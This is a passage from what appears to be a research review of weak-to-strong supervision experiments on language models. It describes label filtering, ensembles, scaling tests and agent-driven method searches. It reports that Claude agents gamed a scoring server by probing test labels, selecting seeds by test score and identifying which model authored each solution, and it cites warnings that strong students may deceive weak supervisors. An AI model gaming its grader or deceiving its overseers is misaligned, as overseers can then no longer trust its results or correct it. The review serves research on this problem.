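Cleaner labels only partly explain why filtering helps. In chess, about 95% of the filtered labels were correct. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the remaining 5% with the official solutions, the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the supervisor's moves that had been counted as wrong above the official ones. When all labels were official solutions, training on the filtered puzzles still gave higher accuracy than training on randomly chosen ones (43.6% versus 39.9%).

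The filter favours easier puzzles, which partly explains why it helps smaller students. A random selection with the same mix of difficulty raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 27.0% to 29.7%, while the filter raised it to 35.4%. The random selection lowered the largest student's accuracy. Most of the solvable models draw inputs at random from a fixed distribution, so the choice of inputs hardly matters in them. The results also confirm that training on correct labels does not always set an upper limit on a student's performance, as Ildiz and colleagues found for linear students.

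### Longer chains with filtered labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also had each chess student supervise the next larger one. In the linear chains, where all students share the same features, relabelling cannot add information about the target. The chess students, by contrast, increased in size, and the filters brought in correct labels.

| Training of Qwen3-14B on chess puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
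| Unfiltered labels from Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered labels through a chain of students | 39.1% |
| Correct labels | 40.0% |
| Filtered labels from Qwen3-0.6B | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels from Qwen3-8B | 46.1% |
| Filtered labels through a chain of students | 48.2% |

The chain added only 1 point without the filter and about 4 points with it. This fits the theory's account of what a chain needs, but the experiment does not separate the effect of larger students from the effect of the correct labels that the filters rely on.

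*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt relabelling without outside information. In its model, the student has learned a set of hidden concepts from pretraining. Training it on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the target, even if the student refines the labels first. Another procedure would converge to the target with enough data, but the paper leaves a practical version for language models to future research.

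### Several supervisors

In the models of Miyoshi and Okada, a group of supervisors helps a slow student to the extent that their errors are independent. The evidence from language models is mixed. In one comparison, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only examples on which two supervisors agreed. This raised OLMo2-13B from 74.7% to 76.7%, but it lowered Qwen3-14B from 86.0% to 85.1% and also hurt the Qwen students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Sang and colleagues had earlier found that combining 17 small supervisors did not help their largest student. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports that combining weak models token by token as they write an answer improves the student.

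Correlated errors are a likely reason for such small benefits. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the variance of an average, averaging three such models reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that number above 1.3. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation probably comes from events that nobody could have predicted, which would make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

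None of these experiments tested the formula directly, which would require varying the correlation between supervisors while keeping their accuracy constant. Li and Cai's claim that supervisors should be weighted by the errors the student inherits also remains untested on language models.

### AI agents that searched for better methods

In Anthropic's 2026 project, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had gained least. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training data, and the rest came from other sources.

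The researchers first tuned several methods by hand, including training only on confident labels. Most had a PGR of around 20%, and the best reached 23%. The researchers then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces, a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any set of predictions. Each copy started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. The agents reached their PGR of 97% after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that agents without separate starting points converged on similar ideas and reached at most about three times the PGR of the human result.

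Several of the successful methods resemble mechanisms in the solvable models.

| Method | PGR | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe | 93% | Finds a direction in the student's activations that behaves like a judgment of quality, then uses the weak labels to choose its sign |
| Error model | 78% | Estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies between examples, and combines its labels with the student's own opinion |
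| Label selection | 75% | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the arrangement of examples in the student's features |
| Confident labels first | 68% | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything at a lower learning rate |

The first method closely resembles the example of a student that knows the target except for its sign. It finds the direction without labels, by requiring opposite answers when the two chat responses swap places. A majority vote of the supervisor's labels then determines which end of the direction means "better". Agreement between the probe and the supervisor also determines how often each example appears in training. A final stage adjusts the student, again without labels, to give confident and consistent answers. The method's success supports the idea that weak labels can elicit a preference that the student already represents, even on a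 task where plain fine-tuning does poorly.

The 97% figure overstates what the methods would achieve without correct labels. The agents could submit predictions without limit, so the correct test labels influenced which methods and settings were kept. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set.

Tests on other tasks better show how general the methods are. The best method had a PGR of 94% at checking mathematical answers and 47% at checking code, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its components. The second method had a PGR of 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the student's own initial predictions, which were much worse there. Wen and colleagues also tried the error model on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy at predicting which answers people found helpful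 rose by 0.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. The student's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect that a better way of asking for them would have helped.

The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor.
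- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which language model had written each solution, since some models were right more often.
- Some agents trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.
- Some changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label.

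Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the first. The scoring server is an imperfect supervisor, and agents that optimize against it find its flaws, much as best-of-k selection finds answers that a reward model overrates.

### New inputs and inputs nobody can check

Weak supervision becomes less reliable when the data change. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter worked when they trained it on one multiple-choice benchmark and used it on others, but became less accurate when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. They also cite earlier work in which confident wrong labels destabilized a student's training after a change in distribution. Most of the solvable models draw the training and test inputs from the same distribution, so they yield no predictions for these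 cases.

It would be a more serious failure if the student behaved well only on inputs its supervisor can check. *Super(ficial)-alignment* warns that strong models may deceive weak ones in this setting. The reward-seeking tests by Højmark and colleagues give related evidence, but they changed the model's beliefs about its grader rather than whether a weak supervisor could judge the inputs.

A supervisor cannot detect such a student using its own labels. Kim and colleagues show that judging by agreement gives wrong scores even without deception. When one language model marks another's answers against its own, it overrates less accurate models because it accepts the mistakes they share, and underrates more accurate models because it marks them wrong wherever they correct it. A judge that is right on 70% of questions would give a perfect student a score of 70%, but would give 100% to a student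 that copied all its mistakes.

### The missing test of the scaling laws

No published experiment appears to test whether a trained language model's error scales as the predicted power of its supervisor's error. In the random-feature networks of Oliveira and Paquette, student error can fall as the square of supervisor error, so cutting the supervisor's error to a quarter would cut the student's to a sixteenth. If the student instead removed a fixed share of its supervisor's error, its error would fall only to a quarter.

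A fourfold range of supervisor errors should therefore be enough to distinguish the two. The 28 supervisors that Xue and colleagues used with Qwen-7B could provide a first check, if their errors vary enough. The student's ceiling error, which remains even when it trains on correct labels, would have to be small or known because it would flatten the curve. Wrong answers in the test set would also flatten it. The theory is also about squared error, and the exponent for classification mistakes may differ.

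Testing Wu and colleagues' result would require training both models on increasing amounts of data and comparing how fast their errors fall. Most experiments on language models vary the size of the supervisor or student instead.

### Predictions and their tests

The table lists the main predictions with the most relevant test of each, including tests from before 2024 where nothing newer is better.

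| Prediction | Model it comes from | Test on language models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors average out, while systematic ones remain | Perceptron and linear students | Burns and colleagues, with artificial errors | Holds, and the final accuracy is roughly as predicted |
| The gain is at least the disagreement | Projection, Charikar and colleagues | Mulgund and Pabbaraju, GPT-2 models on four datasets | Direction holds, but the gain is smaller than the disagreement |
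| The student inherits the errors that its features can express | Projection, Xue and colleagues | 28 supervisors of Qwen-7B on three datasets | Predicts the ranking of supervisors well, but nobody has tested the size |
| Gains are larger when supervisor and student make different mistakes | Projection | *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 12 pairs on 15 tasks | Holds, but modestly once accuracy is taken into account |
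| Accuracy rises and then falls during training on weak labels | Early stopping and forgetting | Burns and colleagues, language tasks and reward modelling | Direction holds, but the cause is uncertain |
| Discarding doubtful labels helps | Self-training, Takahashi | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, three kinds of task | Holds with a filter trained on correct labels, less reliably with the supervisor's confidence |
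| Several supervisors beat one if their errors are independent | Groups of supervisors, Miyoshi and Okada | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, two supervisors that agree | Mixed results, and nobody has varied the correlation directly |
| Relabelling alone adds no information | Linear chains | EleutherAI, two rounds with the same student | Consistent with the prediction |
| Weak labels can select a rule that the student already knows | Pretrained features | Wen and colleagues, consistency probe | Supported, though correct test labels guided the search |
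| Too much selection by a flawed judge raises the error | Best-of-k, Halder and Pehlevan | Halder and Pehlevan, school mathematics | Direction holds, but the error falls more slowly than predicted |
| Agreement with the supervisor cannot reveal what it misses | Hidden factor, Hara and Hino | None that isolates a missing factor | Untested |
| Student error falls as a higher power than supervisor error | Random features, Oliveira and Paquette and Wu and colleagues | None | Untested |
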